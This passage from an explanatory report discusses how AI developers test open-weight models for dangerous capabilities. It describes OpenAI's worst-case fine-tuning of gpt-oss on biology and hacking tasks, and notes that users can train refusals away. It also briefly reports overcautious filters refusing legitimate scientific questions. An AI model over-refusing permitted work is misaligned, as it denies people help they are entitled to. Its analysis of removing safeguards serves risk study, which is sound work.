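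OpenAI's August 2025 release of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, shows how a developer can make a stronger case. Its Preparedness Framework requires tests to match the access attackers will have, including fine-tuning if the company plans to publish the parameters. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They trained it on tasks relevant to biological threats, with web browsing, and separately on hacking challenges.

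The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold in both areas. The retrained model was slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance what such models could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is much better evidence than a record of refusals, because a user could have trained the refusals away. Its main weakness is the comparison with o3, because OpenAI's report did not explain why o3 fell below the biology threshold. If o3 was closer to the threshold than OpenAI thought, the open-weight model may have been too. The researchers also had only 2025 training methods, and anyone with a copy of the model can try newer ones.

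As stronger open-weight models appear, attackers have less reason to use an old one, even if new tools make it more capable. This limits how long a single release matters, but it is little reason to think the total risk is falling, because the stronger models are available to everyone.

### Who has to prove what

When a test finds no dangerous capability, someone still has to decide whether that is enough to consider the model safe. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), Luca Righetti argues that when a model fails a good test, this is strong evidence that it is safe. If a model can't do something that a weapon maker would need to do, nobody has to settle how dangerous its other knowledge is. A pass is harder to interpret, because a model can answer difficult questions without being able to help with a real weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests hard enough that a pass would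 also be convincing evidence of danger.

The argument works well for a weak model and a task that attackers can't avoid. It becomes less useful as models improve and fail fewer of the tasks attackers need. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage instead of relying only on that judgement.

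In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil call for affirmative safety evaluations, in which a company has to show that risks are below an acceptable level before running a dangerous experiment. A failed attack would be one part of the company's case. This rule is safer when an error could be catastrophic and irreversible. But nobody yet knows how to prove some of the necessary claims, such as that no future tool will make a model dangerous, so applying the rule strictly could block harmless models.

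Others think that restrictions need evidence of added harm. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk an open-weight model adds to what people can already do with existing technology, and found that research had not yet answered this for most kinds of misuse. This comparison is sensible, since withholding a model does little good if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. But the 2024 studies were small, and harm can go undetected without good tests.

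The choice of baseline also matters. If each of ten successive releases makes attackers 10% more capable than the previous release did, each increase looks small, but attackers end up 2.6 times as capable. Comparing every release with a fixed baseline shows the total increase. OpenAI defines its High biological threshold by comparison with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons.

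All three companies nevertheless allow some comparison with competitors. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when such a comparison plays a major role in a decision. Google DeepMind can consider the abilities and protections of other public models when it judges whether its own safeguards are adequate. The December assessment warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

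### False reassurance and false alarms

Much of this dispute depends on the relative cost of the two possible mistakes. If relying on a false negative result costs L and acting on a false alarm costs C, a company should stop relying on the result when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds

C ÷ (C + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50%. If false reassurance is 100 times as bad, the limit is about 1%. If we again assume that an absent ability takes 12 months to arrive on average, even a result from a perfect test would stay valid for only 8.3 months in the first case and less than four days in the second. So for the worst harms, no practical testing schedule is enough by itself. The developer needs a model that is clearly far below the threshold, or safeguards that would still work if the test result were wrong.

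Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, who put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, or 0.7% if a trial showed a fivefold uplift. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points would amount to 400 expected deaths that year. This is only a rough estimate of the harm from missing such an uplift, since it treats the forecasters' change of opinion as the effect of AI, and a pandemic could kill far more people.

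False alarms also do harm. An overcautious filter refuses legitimate scientific questions, which METR expects to matter more as AI becomes more useful to researchers. A finding that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level can halt its development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But many false alarms are easy to correct. A company can add a filter to a hosted model, retest the model, and remove the filter a few weeks later if the danger was not there. OpenAI may also have been responding to a false alarm when it delayed publishing the full GPT-2 for nine months, but people could still use the model afterwards.

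For an open-weight release, the consequences of waiting and of releasing too early are much less even. Waiting another three months for a better test delays the benefits by three months, whereas a mistaken release is permanent. Waiting can still be the worse choice if the likely harm is small, as with a model that writes slightly better spam. But if the concern is help with a pandemic pathogen, a failed attempt that would justify keeping a hosted model online for another month is not enough to justify releasing its weights.
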